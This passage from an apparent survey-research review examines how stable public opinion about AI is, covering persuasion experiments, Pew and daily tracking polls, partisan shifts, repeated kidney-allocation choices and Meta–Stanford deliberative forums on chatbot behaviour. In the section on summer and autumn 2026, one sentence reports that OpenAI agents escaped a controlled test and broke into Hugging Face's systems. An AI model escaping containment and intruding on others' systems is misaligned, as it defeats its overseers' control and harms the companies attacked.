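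The people who had heard least about the subject raised their estimates most often. Among the 15 who had heard only a little, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. All these groups had started with similar estimates, so the least informed didn't simply have more room to raise theirs.

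The newcomers could have learned something, since the arguments were new only to them. They could also have been easier to impress, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. It had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people answered before they went home. The speaker was also one of the two researchers. Two experts changed their minds, which is too few to support any conclusion about experts.

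Newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. Spending an hour on a subject isn't an obvious reason to become that much more confident about humanity's future. Readers in the energy experiment felt less informed after reading a short text, which is easier to reconcile with learning.

A better test would randomly assign people to hear one side or both, then question them again some weeks later. Without the second interview, it's hard to tell people who were convinced by the stronger argument from people who agree with whoever spoke last.

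### Choosing between policies

Researchers can also vary the policy instead of the arguments, to see whether its content affects people's choices. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment of this kind, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals aimed to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices, a design called a *conjoint experiment*.

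Safety had the largest effect. Proposals that aimed at safety won about 56% of the time, and proposals that aimed at innovation about 44%. These figures understate the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, and people could only choose on other grounds. If *s* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

$$0.57\,s + 0.43 \times 0.5 = 0.56$$

which gives *s* ≈ 0.6. When people had to choose between the two aims, about six in ten chose safety.

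People's choices fit their other views and varied with the use of AI, patterns that random answers wouldn't produce. Those who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly. The preference for international rules was clear among people who favored cooperation between countries and nearly absent among those who put national sovereignty first. People preferred that governments, rather than technology firms, write the rules for AI in policing and war, but had no clear preference between the two for workplace rules.

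The answers were also noisy. People chose the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time, regardless of its content. About four in ten failed an attention check, though it was a demanding one that told them to ignore the apparent question and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". The preference for government rules was three to four percentage points stronger in the second and third sets of pairs than in the first. The preference for safety didn't vary in this way, and preferences in general were, if anything, slightly stronger among people who passed the attention check. This fits Achen's account, in which careless answers obscure real attitudes but don't create them.

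The 3,274 people who answered all three quiz questions about AI correctly preferred safety about as much as everyone else did, though they were more in favor of government rules. The preference for safety was 8.5 percentage points weaker among people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. This gap may have more to do with social position than with knowledge of AI, although three quiz questions are a crude measure of knowledge.

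The averages can't show whether nearly everyone leans mildly toward safety or, as in Converse's account, a few people always choose it while the rest answer at random. Each person's nine choices could help settle this.

Safety may also have done well because the proposals did not say what people would have to give up for it. However, the researchers described the benefits and risks of AI before each set of pairs, so people had at least just read what innovation might bring.

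### Adding a party label

The workers who read expert comments and the people who compared proposals had to judge them without knowing their party's position, which voters usually learn before long. In 2013 the political scientist James Druckman and colleagues published experiments on American energy and immigration policy. Participants weighed the arguments on their merits when the parties weren't far apart. But if they heard that the parties were sharply divided, they followed their own party even when it had the weaker argument, and felt more confident in their opinions.

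This complicates the idea that firmer opinions are better. If the same thing happened with AI, people's answers would change less between surveys and they would be harder to sway, but they would pay less attention to what the policies do. A researcher could test this by showing everyone the same AI rule and telling each person, at random, that Democrats support it, that Republicans support it, or nothing about party support.

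The energy experiment is the closest test among these. It attributed the same text to either a scientist or a journalist. Responses differed clearly by source on only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and with so many comparisons, that difference could easily be chance. But few people feel loyal to scientists or journalists the way they do to a party.

In early 2023, Republican and Democratic workers on Mechanical Turk didn't differ significantly in their views on AI in public policy. In the seven-country experiment almost three years later, people on the left and right still had similar preferences. The researchers who ran the 2023 experiment warned that this openness might be temporary, as it had been with climate change and vaccines.

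## Surveys repeated over time and the effect of news

The experiments with arguments and news stories followed people for a couple of months at most. Pollsters have to ask the same question for years to learn whether opinion about AI keeps changing with the news or settles. Pew Research Center (2026) has published results from six surveys that each asked whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life.

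| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points in under eight months and then stopped rising. The later readings are all within two points of each other, a difference that chance could easily produce. About two-thirds of the rise came from the middle answer, and most of the rest came from people who had been more excited.

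The jump in concern between December 2022 and the following summer is real. Both surveys were entirely online and used the same wording, since Pew had already dropped the sentence about computer programs that learn human tasks that introduced the question in 2021. The cause of the jump is less clear. The December survey took place about two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, when probably few people had used it. By the following summer, many had tried it or read about it, and technology leaders had published their letter asking for a pause. With no survey in between, we can't tell whether concern rose suddenly or gradually. Some people may also have been thinking of robots in 2022 and chatbots in 2023.

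The plateau could hide growing concern, because the question measures only which feeling is stronger. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Quinnipiac University, which used a different question, did find a change. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told its pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, well up on the year before, according to Vesti.bg's *AI не успява да спечели доверието на хората*, a Bulgarian report on the poll.

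### Young people

Concern about AI among adults under 30 has kept rising instead of levelling off after one jump. The share more concerned than excited was 31% in 2021, 39% in 2024 and 55% in 2026, according to Pew figures in Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Tynes (2026), in *Pew*, reports 47% for 2025, so the share rose eight points a year for two years while the national total hardly changed. Among people aged 30 and over, the increase came mainly in the first two years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

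People under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, so the 16-point rise in their concern since 2024 should have raised the figure for all adults by about three points, but it rose by only one. This suggests that concern among older people fell by two or three points, though rounding and chance could account for the apparent drop.

Some of the change among the young may come from turnover in the age group rather than from people changing their minds. Between 2021 and 2026, people from nearly five of the group's twelve birth years turned 30 and left it, and people who had been in middle school or high school replaced them. A teenager who has done homework with ChatGPT since age 14 may already have a negative view of AI when they enter the group.

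### Eleven people a day

Yearly surveys can't show in which month opinion changed. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey that questions 11 Americans every day. (Jones is a sociologist at Stony Brook University, not the Gallup analyst of the same name.) From April 18, 2024 to May 31, 2026, a total of 8,551 people rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a scale from −3 to +3.

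Average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30, but it seems to have risen before it fell. When Jones fitted two straight lines to the data, support rose by 0.41 points a year until about April 18, 2025, give or take five weeks, and then fell by 0.98 points a year. On those slopes, support fell by about one point from its peak, roughly twice the difference between the first and last 30 days.

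Jones gives the two monthly averages a margin of error of about 0.05, which looks too small. Each average comes from about 330 people, and given the spread of answers implied by his comparison of men and women, the margin would be nearly 0.2. Even with that larger margin, the fall is too large to be due to chance.

The survey reaches only 11 people a day, which makes the effect of news hard to detect. The same calculation gives a margin of about one point on a single day's average. Even if one pools the seven days before an event and compares them with the seven days after, support has to shift by about half a point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and it fell by only that much over the entire two years. The lack of obvious spikes is therefore weak evidence that headlines don't matter, though it does count against the idea that the public swings between enthusiasm and panic.

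The reasons people gave also changed. Among the 5,965 who explained their answer, the odds of mentioning water or electricity multiplied by about 6.5 each year. In Zaller and Feldman's terms, people had acquired a new consideration against AI, probably from the argument over data centers.

Jones also ran a weekly survey from 2020 to 2022, which asked how much people opposed or supported the development of AI. In April 2022 the average was 0.48 points above neutral on a seven-point scale. Four years later, after the release of ChatGPT and the developments that followed, the average in his daily survey was 0.46 above neutral. Those two numbers alone would suggest that attitudes hadn't changed, but the match is partly luck, because the wording differs and people may agree with a statement more readily than they choose "support".

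### Two trackers that complicate the picture

Since 2021, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has measured Americans' views of AI systems that might have feelings. It had 3,500 respondents across one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. Over that period, people became more concerned for the welfare of AI and felt more threatened by it. In 2023, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, and 69% supported banning sentient AI. These views are compatible, since a person can think it wrong both to create such a being and to mistreat one. Both are consistent with a public that had started to take the possibility of sentient AI more seriously, in the same period as the jump in concern in Pew's surveys.

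However, the 69% is a poor guide to how many people want a government ban. When Dreksler and colleagues asked in May 2024 whether governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, 31% agreed. The two surveys were about a year apart, but they used different wording and different samples, so the gap between them is not good evidence that support for a ban fell. That gap is also far larger than nearly every change over time in this section.

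Survey results can depend on who is sampled, even when the questions are identical. In late 2024, Sentience Institute asked the same questions of 1,099 Americans recruited by Ipsos and 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a paid-survey website, for its *AIMS Survey 2024*. Some answers differed significantly between the two groups, and a write-up of the comparison is titled *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*. Jones also recruits through Prolific. If its users are always somewhat keener on AI than other Americans, his averages are too high but the decline is real. But part of the decline could reflect a change in the kind of person who signs up, if that has shifted since 2024.

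The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC* points in the opposite direction from Jones. Over four waves from mid-2024 to December 2025, the share of Americans who called AI's effect on society positive grew to a majority. Negative views did not decline, and the neutral group shrank. For comparison, about three-quarters called the effect of science positive in every wave, which is roughly what a settled opinion looks like.

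The majority in favor of AI is hard to reconcile with other polls. Early in 2026, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 17% expected AI to affect the country positively over the next ten years and 42% negatively. People may judge AI's effects to date more favorably than the effects they expect, which would explain part of the difference. The South Carolina questionnaire also asks at length about AI assistants and their uses, which may raise approval because Americans tend to like AI products more than AI's possible effects on society. Neither explanation accounts for support falling in one series while approval rose in another over most of 2025. Changes in who responded probably explain part of at least one of the two trends.

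### The same people, asked again

All these series survey different people each time. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam instead followed the same individuals during the months when most people first heard of ChatGPT. They analyzed four rounds of interviews, held between January and October 2023, with a panel of Dutch adults that shrank from 1,212 people to 750. They also collected 2,056 news articles about ChatGPT from the same period and used software to classify what each sentence implied about it as positive, negative or neutral. They combined these classifications with how often each person read each newspaper or website to estimate what coverage that person had probably seen.

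People learned about ChatGPT from the news. Awareness rose from 56% in the first survey round to 88% in the last, and people who read more of the coverage learned about it sooner. Among those who hadn't yet heard of ChatGPT, the statistical model predicts that 54% of heavy news readers would learn about it by the next interview, compared with 45% of light readers.

The tone of the coverage had no detectable effect on what people thought. Respondents rated whether ChatGPT would make society worse or better on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.58 in the first round and 3.59 in the last. It dipped to 3.32 in March and April, around the time of the open letter on pausing AI, so the dip may be a brief reaction to news. It may equally come from people who had only just heard of ChatGPT, because the researchers asked for a rating only from those who knew of it.

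The lack of an effect from tone is more credible because the same measure of news exposure did detect an effect on awareness. But the measure is crude, because it relies on reading habits that people reported at the start, and someone who reads a newspaper every day may skip every article about technology. The tone of the coverage also hardly changed during 2023, so opinion had little change to respond to. The results therefore can't show how people would respond to a disaster.

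The panel also gives some idea of how stable individual views were. If two people differed by one point on whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse, they differed on average by about 0.65 to 0.75 points at the next interview, two to four months later. A one-point difference on how large its effect would be shrank to about 0.5 points. People seem to have had firmer views on whether ChatGPT would be good or bad for society than on how much it would matter.

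Both figures probably overstate somewhat how stable people's attitudes are. The statistical model allows for errors that reverse from one interview to the next, which can push the figures above the plain correlation between two sets of answers. Dubèl and colleagues also removed people who answered carelessly and anyone who said they knew ChatGPT in one round but denied it in a later one. They suspected that this second group had learned that answering "no" let them skip questions. Removing these people is a sensible way to clean data, but it also excludes some respondents of the kind Converse was writing about.

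Test-retest data of this kind are scarce for AI. In the experiment with workers and expert comments and the one by Battiston and colleagues, people were questioned again, but to see whether a text had a lasting effect. The comparison groups, who had read nothing about AI, could show how often people repeat their answers when nobody has tried to persuade them.

Pew may already have better data. Everyone who answers its AI question belongs to a standing panel, so some people have probably answered it in several years. A table comparing their 2025 and 2026 answers would show whether the 50% and the 52% are mostly the same Americans or whether many people switched in each direction. That table would be more useful than another national poll for deciding between Converse and his critics on AI.

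### The summer and autumn of 2026

If news affects public opinion about AI, that opinion should have changed in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit over the danger of human extinction, and the heads of major AI companies called for slower development.

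A question that Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. In the poll that ended on September 20, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August sample was about as large, chance could produce a gap of nearly four points, so the real change may have been anywhere from zero to a rise of about seven points. That range rules out another jump like the one in 2023, even though 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about the companies' calls for a slowdown.

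It shows little about how the attack on Hugging Face affected attitudes, however, because the attack came before the August reading. The attack was the first of the summer's events, so the two figures are not a full "before and after" comparison.

Other polls from September show what people thought then, but not whether their views had changed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow it but not stop it. It isn't clear that this view is new, since YouGov's most plainly worded question about a six-month pause found 57% in favor in April 2023. Opposition was higher then, at 22%, but a pause of a fixed length is a more definite proposal than slowing down.

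Fear of AI may well have grown, but comparing polls that asked different questions can't show by how much. In April 2023, 46% told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Two years later, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that 56% worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. On a chart, these figures would appear to show fear rising faster and faster, even though threatening humanity's future is much broader than ending the human race, and each pollster used its own answer options and sample.

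Even asking identical questions in June and October would not isolate the effect of the attack, because by October people had also heard about the resignation, the calls to slow down and two months of campaign advertisements about data centers. And if worry was already growing, as Quinnipiac's March poll suggests, part of any increase would have happened without the attack. Pew finished its 2026 survey on June 28, which gives it a clean baseline, but if it keeps to yearly surveys, its next one will reflect a whole year of events.

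Jones's survey is better placed, because it was due to keep running every day and he publishes the individual answers. The attack and the companies' calls were about two months apart, so a researcher could compare the 30 days before and after each. With 330 people per month, a shift of about a quarter of a point would be distinguishable from chance, so the comparison would detect a large reaction to either event but miss a small one. The researcher would then have to check again in the winter, since worry that follows a shocking event can fade within months, as worry about gun policy did after the Uvalde shooting.

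### Are the parties pulling apart?

The total share of people more concerned than excited about AI has stayed flat in Pew's surveys since 2023, but Democrats have replaced Republicans as the more concerned party. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026), show this share for each party, including independents who lean toward it.

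| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Concern rose by almost the same amount in both parties in 2023, 14 and 15 points, which suggests that people were reacting to the technology or to news about it rather than to their politicians. It then fell by ten points among Republicans and rose by ten among Democrats. Republicans had been 13 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned and became seven points less likely, while the national figure barely changed.

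Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties showed no significant change. This roughly fits Zaller's account of elite influence, since committed partisans tend to hear more of what their side's politicians say and are more willing to accept it.

Jones found a similar crossing that happened earlier. From December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, average support for AI development was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Jones suggests that people may be happier about a powerful technology when their own party is in charge of it. He also mentions Elon Musk's growing association with AI, which may have put Democrats off. The timing fits both explanations, and he can't distinguish between them with his data.

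Forecasts about jobs have changed in the same way. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In 2026, the shares were 68% and 75%. Both parties live in the same labor market, so if people had been responding only to changes in employment, Republicans' forecasts should have shifted as well. Democrats may work in different occupations or read different news, or they may now be using the question partly to express their opinion of the people running the AI companies.

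Some of this change may come from people switching parties rather than changing their minds about AI. Pew sorts people by the party they favor at the time of each survey, so its 2026 figures for Republicans don't separate longtime Republicans who like AI from former Democrats who do. Party switching alone is unlikely to produce a 20-point turnaround in three years, but a panel, which surveys the same people each time, could show how much it contributed.

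Majorities of both parties still favor strict regulation of AI. In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said the government should strictly regulate it. Eichen and colleagues, the political scientists who ran the poll, wrote that the parties were "of one mind" because party made no significant difference after they controlled for ideology, age, income and other characteristics. With a 12-point gap, that overstates their agreement. Ideology and party overlap so heavily in the United States that controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties, and Pew's figures show that attitudes have been shifting along ideological lines.

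The gap was wider in the Annenberg survey of February and March 2026, in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. We can't conclude that the gap doubled within a year, because respondents were grading the government's performance, and Democrats had a reason to give a Republican administration a low grade whatever they thought of AI. A question about what the law should be is a better test of whether the parties disagree on policy.

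Democrats and Republicans could still divide over AI regulation if Democrats keep growing more worried about AI and Republicans less. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative wanted more regulation, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. So far, voters have less of a party line to follow on AI regulation than on most other issues. In the same survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey.

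## Judgments about how AI systems should behave, repeated and after deliberation

Legislators decide whether governments should regulate AI, but the people who build a chatbot decide narrower questions, such as whether it may flirt with a user or draw on last month's conversations. They can collect ordinary people's moral judgments and train the chatbot to follow them. Researchers who collect such judgments usually ask each person only once, which is a problem if people would answer differently on another day.

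Judgments about how AI systems should behave could be steadier than opinions about AI in general, because they concern a concrete case with the facts provided, or less steady, because hardly anyone has thought about the case before.

### The same two patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with a choice that AI researchers have used to design software for allocating organs. In ten sessions over two weeks, they showed people pairs of imaginary patients and asked which one should get the only available kidney. In the second, larger study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, the elderly relatives who depended on them, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards, and their weight.

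Each session had 60 questions. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their traits, so the repeats were hard to spot. They calculated how often each participant made their usual choice. Someone who picked the same patient 16 times out of 20 scored 80%.

Three of the pairs in the second study were easy. At least 99% of all answers favored the same patient, and people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided people. The more popular patient received 53% to 72% of answers, and people made their usual choice 86% to 88% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the share of changed answers in contested cases as 10% to 18%, but the detailed results from both studies show 10% to 14%.

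These scores draw on up to 20 answers per person, so they can help to decide between the explanations for unstable answers in a way that Converse's three interviews couldn't. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would make their "usual" choice about 59% of the time on average, and would reach 80% only about once in 100 tries. In each contested case, 15 to 23 people never varied, and three or four scored below 60%. Another 20 to 25 people scored between 80% and 99%, so they evidently had a leaning but sometimes went against it. Zaller and Feldman's theory and Achen's measurement error can both explain this group, but a simple split between people with fixed views and people who answer at random can't.

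The spread of scores suggests that two answers from the same person to the same contested case would match about 80% of the time. Converse's figure was about 65%, but his interviews were two years apart, while these sessions took place within two weeks.

The participants may also have given steadier answers than most people would. Only 52 of the 82 recruits in the second study answered enough questions to be included, and those who kept returning to choose between kidney patients were probably conscientious. By the end they had made hundreds of these choices, so some may have worked out a rule for making them.

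### Why people changed their answers

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's choices varied. In one contested case, people took an average of 9.1 seconds when they made their usual choice and 13.7 seconds when they went against it. They also rarely clicked on the wrong patient. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of the repeated cases.

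The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much. In one easy pair, the patients differed on all five traits, as they did in the contested pairs, yet people made their usual choice 99% of the time.

The best explanation is that some cases were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each trait, using a standard model of choices between two options:

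$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_j \beta_j\,(a_j - b_j)$$

Here *P(A)* is the chance that the person chooses patient A, *a* and *b* are the two patients' values on trait *j*, and *β* is the weight the person gives that trait. Suppose someone gives each extra year of life a weight of 0.2 and each dependent relative a weight of 1. If patient A would gain five more years but patient B has one more dependent, these cancel out and the person chooses A half the time. If A would instead gain 20 more years, the difference is 3 in A's favor and the person chooses A about 95% of the time. The person's weights are the same in both cases, but their repeated answers would vary much more in the first.

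In the contested cases, people did change their answers more often when the model scored the two patients as nearly equal (the rank correlation between consistency and the gap in scores was 0.54). The test is slightly circular, because the repeated pairs made up a fifth of the answers that the researchers used to estimate the model's weights. A person who split evenly on a pair would therefore tend to get weights that gave the two patients nearly equal scores.

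Close calls are also the cases a developer most needs to ask about, since people already agree on the easy ones. Active learning software uses a person's earlier answers to pick the most informative next question, which will often be a close call. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), researchers who use active learning need to consider how much people's answers are likely to vary.

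### One person's values or everyone's

How much this wavering matters depends on how a developer uses the answers. In one contested case, 63% of answers favored the first patient. Assuming everyone strayed from their usual choice equally often, about 68% of people usually preferred that patient. The wavering made the majority look a little smaller but didn't reverse it. A developer who wants one rule for all users could tolerate an error of that size.

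This is a bigger problem for an assistant that is supposed to learn one person's values. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each day and used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person from different days made the same prediction for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. The researchers were surprised that people agreed with themselves so little more than with strangers.

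That comparison understates how consistent the participants were, though, because the models of the same person each drew on a single day's answers and were therefore less accurate than the models of different people, which drew on all their sessions. Models of an imaginary participant who followed one fixed rule every day agreed with each other only 89% of the time. So about half of the 20% disagreement probably comes from having too little data, and the rest from people choosing differently on different days.

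### An option people didn't have

Participants in the kidney study could not answer "toss a coin", so a person who thought two patients had equally good claims still had to choose one, and might reasonably choose the other the next day. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that such a person's view could be consistent even though their answers change.

The best-known collection of moral judgments about how machines should behave has the same gap. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results of the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people around the world decided whom a driverless car should kill when a crash was unavoidable. Each scene offered two outcomes, such as hitting an old man or a child. People tended to spare the young over the old and larger groups over smaller ones, and some of these preferences varied between countries.

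In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray asked similar questions but let people say that the car should treat both sides equally. Most people then wanted the car to ignore personal traits such as age and sex. The preference for the young in the forced choices therefore largely reflected whom people would spare if the car had to discriminate, not whether they thought it should.

A made-up example shows how far the two answers can differ. Suppose 70% of people want cars to ignore age and the other 30% want cars to favor children. If four in five of the first group and all of the second spare the child when forced to choose, the result is 86% for sparing the child. A carmaker who turned that figure into a rule would be going against what 70% of people want.

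Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem. People who would rather not discriminate by age may still pick the child every time, because they use age as a tie-breaker. In the kidney study, people without a tie-breaker would look unstable for the same reason, that the answer they wanted wasn't available. A steady answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the developer has understood what people want.

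The same thing can happen with chatbots. Developers often train them on the choices of raters who see two replies and pick the better one. If a rater thinks both replies are fine, or both are bad, and has no way to say so, the developer records a preference the rater doesn't hold.

### A weekend spent discussing chatbots

In October 2023 Meta, which makes chatbots, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a *deliberative poll* on how chatbots should behave. In a deliberative poll, people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

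Participants considered 38 proposals, and arguments for and against each, over a weekend of video calls. Software ran the small groups and prompted people who hadn't spoken. Unlike the Moral Machine, the survey let people choose a middle position or say they didn't know. The table gives the share in favor of each of four proposals before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
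|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a person's past conversations, even without telling them | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use past conversations if people know and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romance | 38% → 38% | 26% → 37% | 30% → 37% | 37% → 37% |

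Some of these changes are large for a single weekend. But people who answer a survey twice may change their answers for other reasons, such as something in the news or having had time to think. The lab therefore also surveyed a control group of 1,108 people who had expressed interest in the forum but did not take part in it. The effect of deliberation is the change among participants minus the change in the control group:

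$$\text{effect} = (P_2 - P_1) - (C_2 - C_1)$$

Forum participants and a control group rated AI systems' use of past conversations without telling people, on a scale from 0 to 10, in two surveys. In the United States, the participants' average rating fell by 0.97 points between the surveys, and the control group's fell by 0.37. The effect of deliberation was therefore 0.60 points, and more than a third of the participants' drop would have happened without it. In Brazil, the control group's average rating hardly changed, so almost all of the participants' 1.06-point drop can be attributed to the forum.

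American participants raised their average rating of humanlike chatbots by 0.10 points after deliberating, while a control group that didn't deliberate raised its rating by 0.40. The five-point rise in the share of American participants in favor is therefore not evidence that deliberation made people more favorable toward these chatbots. In Spain, however, deliberation raised the average rating by about 0.7 points relative to the change in the control group.

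The German result on romance is harder to interpret. Deliberation appears to have raised support by a statistically significant 0.6 points. But the participants had started more than a point below the control group, and after the weekend they were still slightly below it. The discussions may have persuaded them, or their first answers may have been unusually negative by chance.

### What stayed the same

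The lab compared the two groups on 36 questions in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. It found a significant effect of deliberation in 30 of them, when chance alone would produce about seven. Deliberation clearly changed some opinions, but on most questions any effect was too small to detect, which usually means less than about half a point.

People who didn't deliberate also gave steady answers as a group. The control group's average rating changed significantly in 13 of the 144 cases, not many more than the roughly seven expected by chance. Averages can't show whether individuals gave the same answer twice, but the lab has both sets of answers from all 1,108 people and could calculate how often they did. That would be some of the most useful evidence available on whether opinions about chatbots formed without deliberation are non-attitudes.

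The order of people's preferences hardly changed. Americans rated 25 aspects of chatbot behavior on the 0-to-10 scale, not counting the questions about sources of information. Their average ratings before and after deliberation had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.98 between the control group's two surveys. A developer who used only the first survey to pick the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated aspects would have chosen mostly the same ones as after deliberation.

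Even before they were briefed, people cared whether users were informed. In the first American survey, 47% favored humanlike chatbots if users knew they were talking to an AI, but only 23% favored them if users might not know. People who answered at random wouldn't draw that distinction. After the weekend, the figures were 52% and 19%.

Deliberation did widen the gap between popular and unpopular proposals. The spread of the American participants' average ratings across proposals grew by about 18%, compared with 2% in the control group. Random answers pull averages toward the middle, so people may have answered less randomly once they understood the questions. Talking to people who mostly agreed with them may also have made their views more extreme. The averages fit both explanations, which have very different implications for a developer.

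### People who didn't know

Much of the change came from people who had at first given no opinion. The share of American participants who didn't know whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role fell from 23.5% before the forum to 12.9% afterwards. Support for the restriction rose from 43% to 58%, while opposition fell by less than three points. In Germany, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose by 11.5 points and opposition barely changed, so that rise also came mostly from people who had been undecided or in the middle.

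These are net changes, and some people probably switched in each direction. Still, many people were forming a view for the first time, as we might expect on questions this unfamiliar, so the usual picture of deliberation, in which one side convinces the other, doesn't seem to fit well.

The balance of opinion did reverse in some countries on whether chatbots should be humanlike in general. In Spain, the share in favor rose from 38% to 54% and overtook the share against. Germany moved the other way, from 42% for and 37% against to 40% for and 45% against. The published comparison with the control group leaves out this question, so we can't tell how much of either change came from deliberation. A company that wanted one chatbot personality for every country would have found slightly more support for a humanlike one in Germany than in Spain before the weekend, and much less after it.

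Participants changed their views without learning much about the technology. The share of Americans who chose the accurate definition of how chatbots work rose from 30% before the forum to 37% afterwards, while in Brazil the share fell slightly. The share who answered correctly about hallucinations rose more, by 16 to 21 points in the other three countries.

### Who gave up a weekend

Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say the results apply to each country's population. The participants resembled the control group in age and sex, but both groups consisted of people who had said they were interested in the forum. Only about 9% of the people YouGov first interviewed took part.

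The forum's participants probably knew AI better than most people did. Nearly 60% of the Americans among them had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot by October 2023, while Pew's figure for all American adults was only about half in February 2026. Non-users in the forum were generally more cautious, so a representative group might have wanted stricter limits. The gaps between users and non-users mostly narrowed during the weekend, which suggests that deliberation may make it matter less who takes part.

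The second survey followed the weekend, so the results can't show whether the new views lasted. Participants could change their minds again after, say, six months of using a humanlike chatbot.

### Later forums

Meta and Stanford held another forum in October 2024, on *AI agents*, which carry out tasks for people as well as answer questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, along with a control group of 1,033. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants broadly supported personalized AI within limits.

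In November 2025 five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, joined Meta for a forum with 503 people in India and the United States. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants became more open to these riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to ask for approval before finalizing an action. They also preferred agents that asked about a user's cultural norms to agents that guessed. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

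The importance of being informed came up in both the 2023 forum and the one two years later, which involved different people and a different kind of system. This is some evidence of a lasting preference, but the same lab ran both forums and few people would say they'd rather not be told, which weakens it. The two summaries describe what participants wanted but not how many wanted it before the forums, so they are little help in judging how stable these views are.

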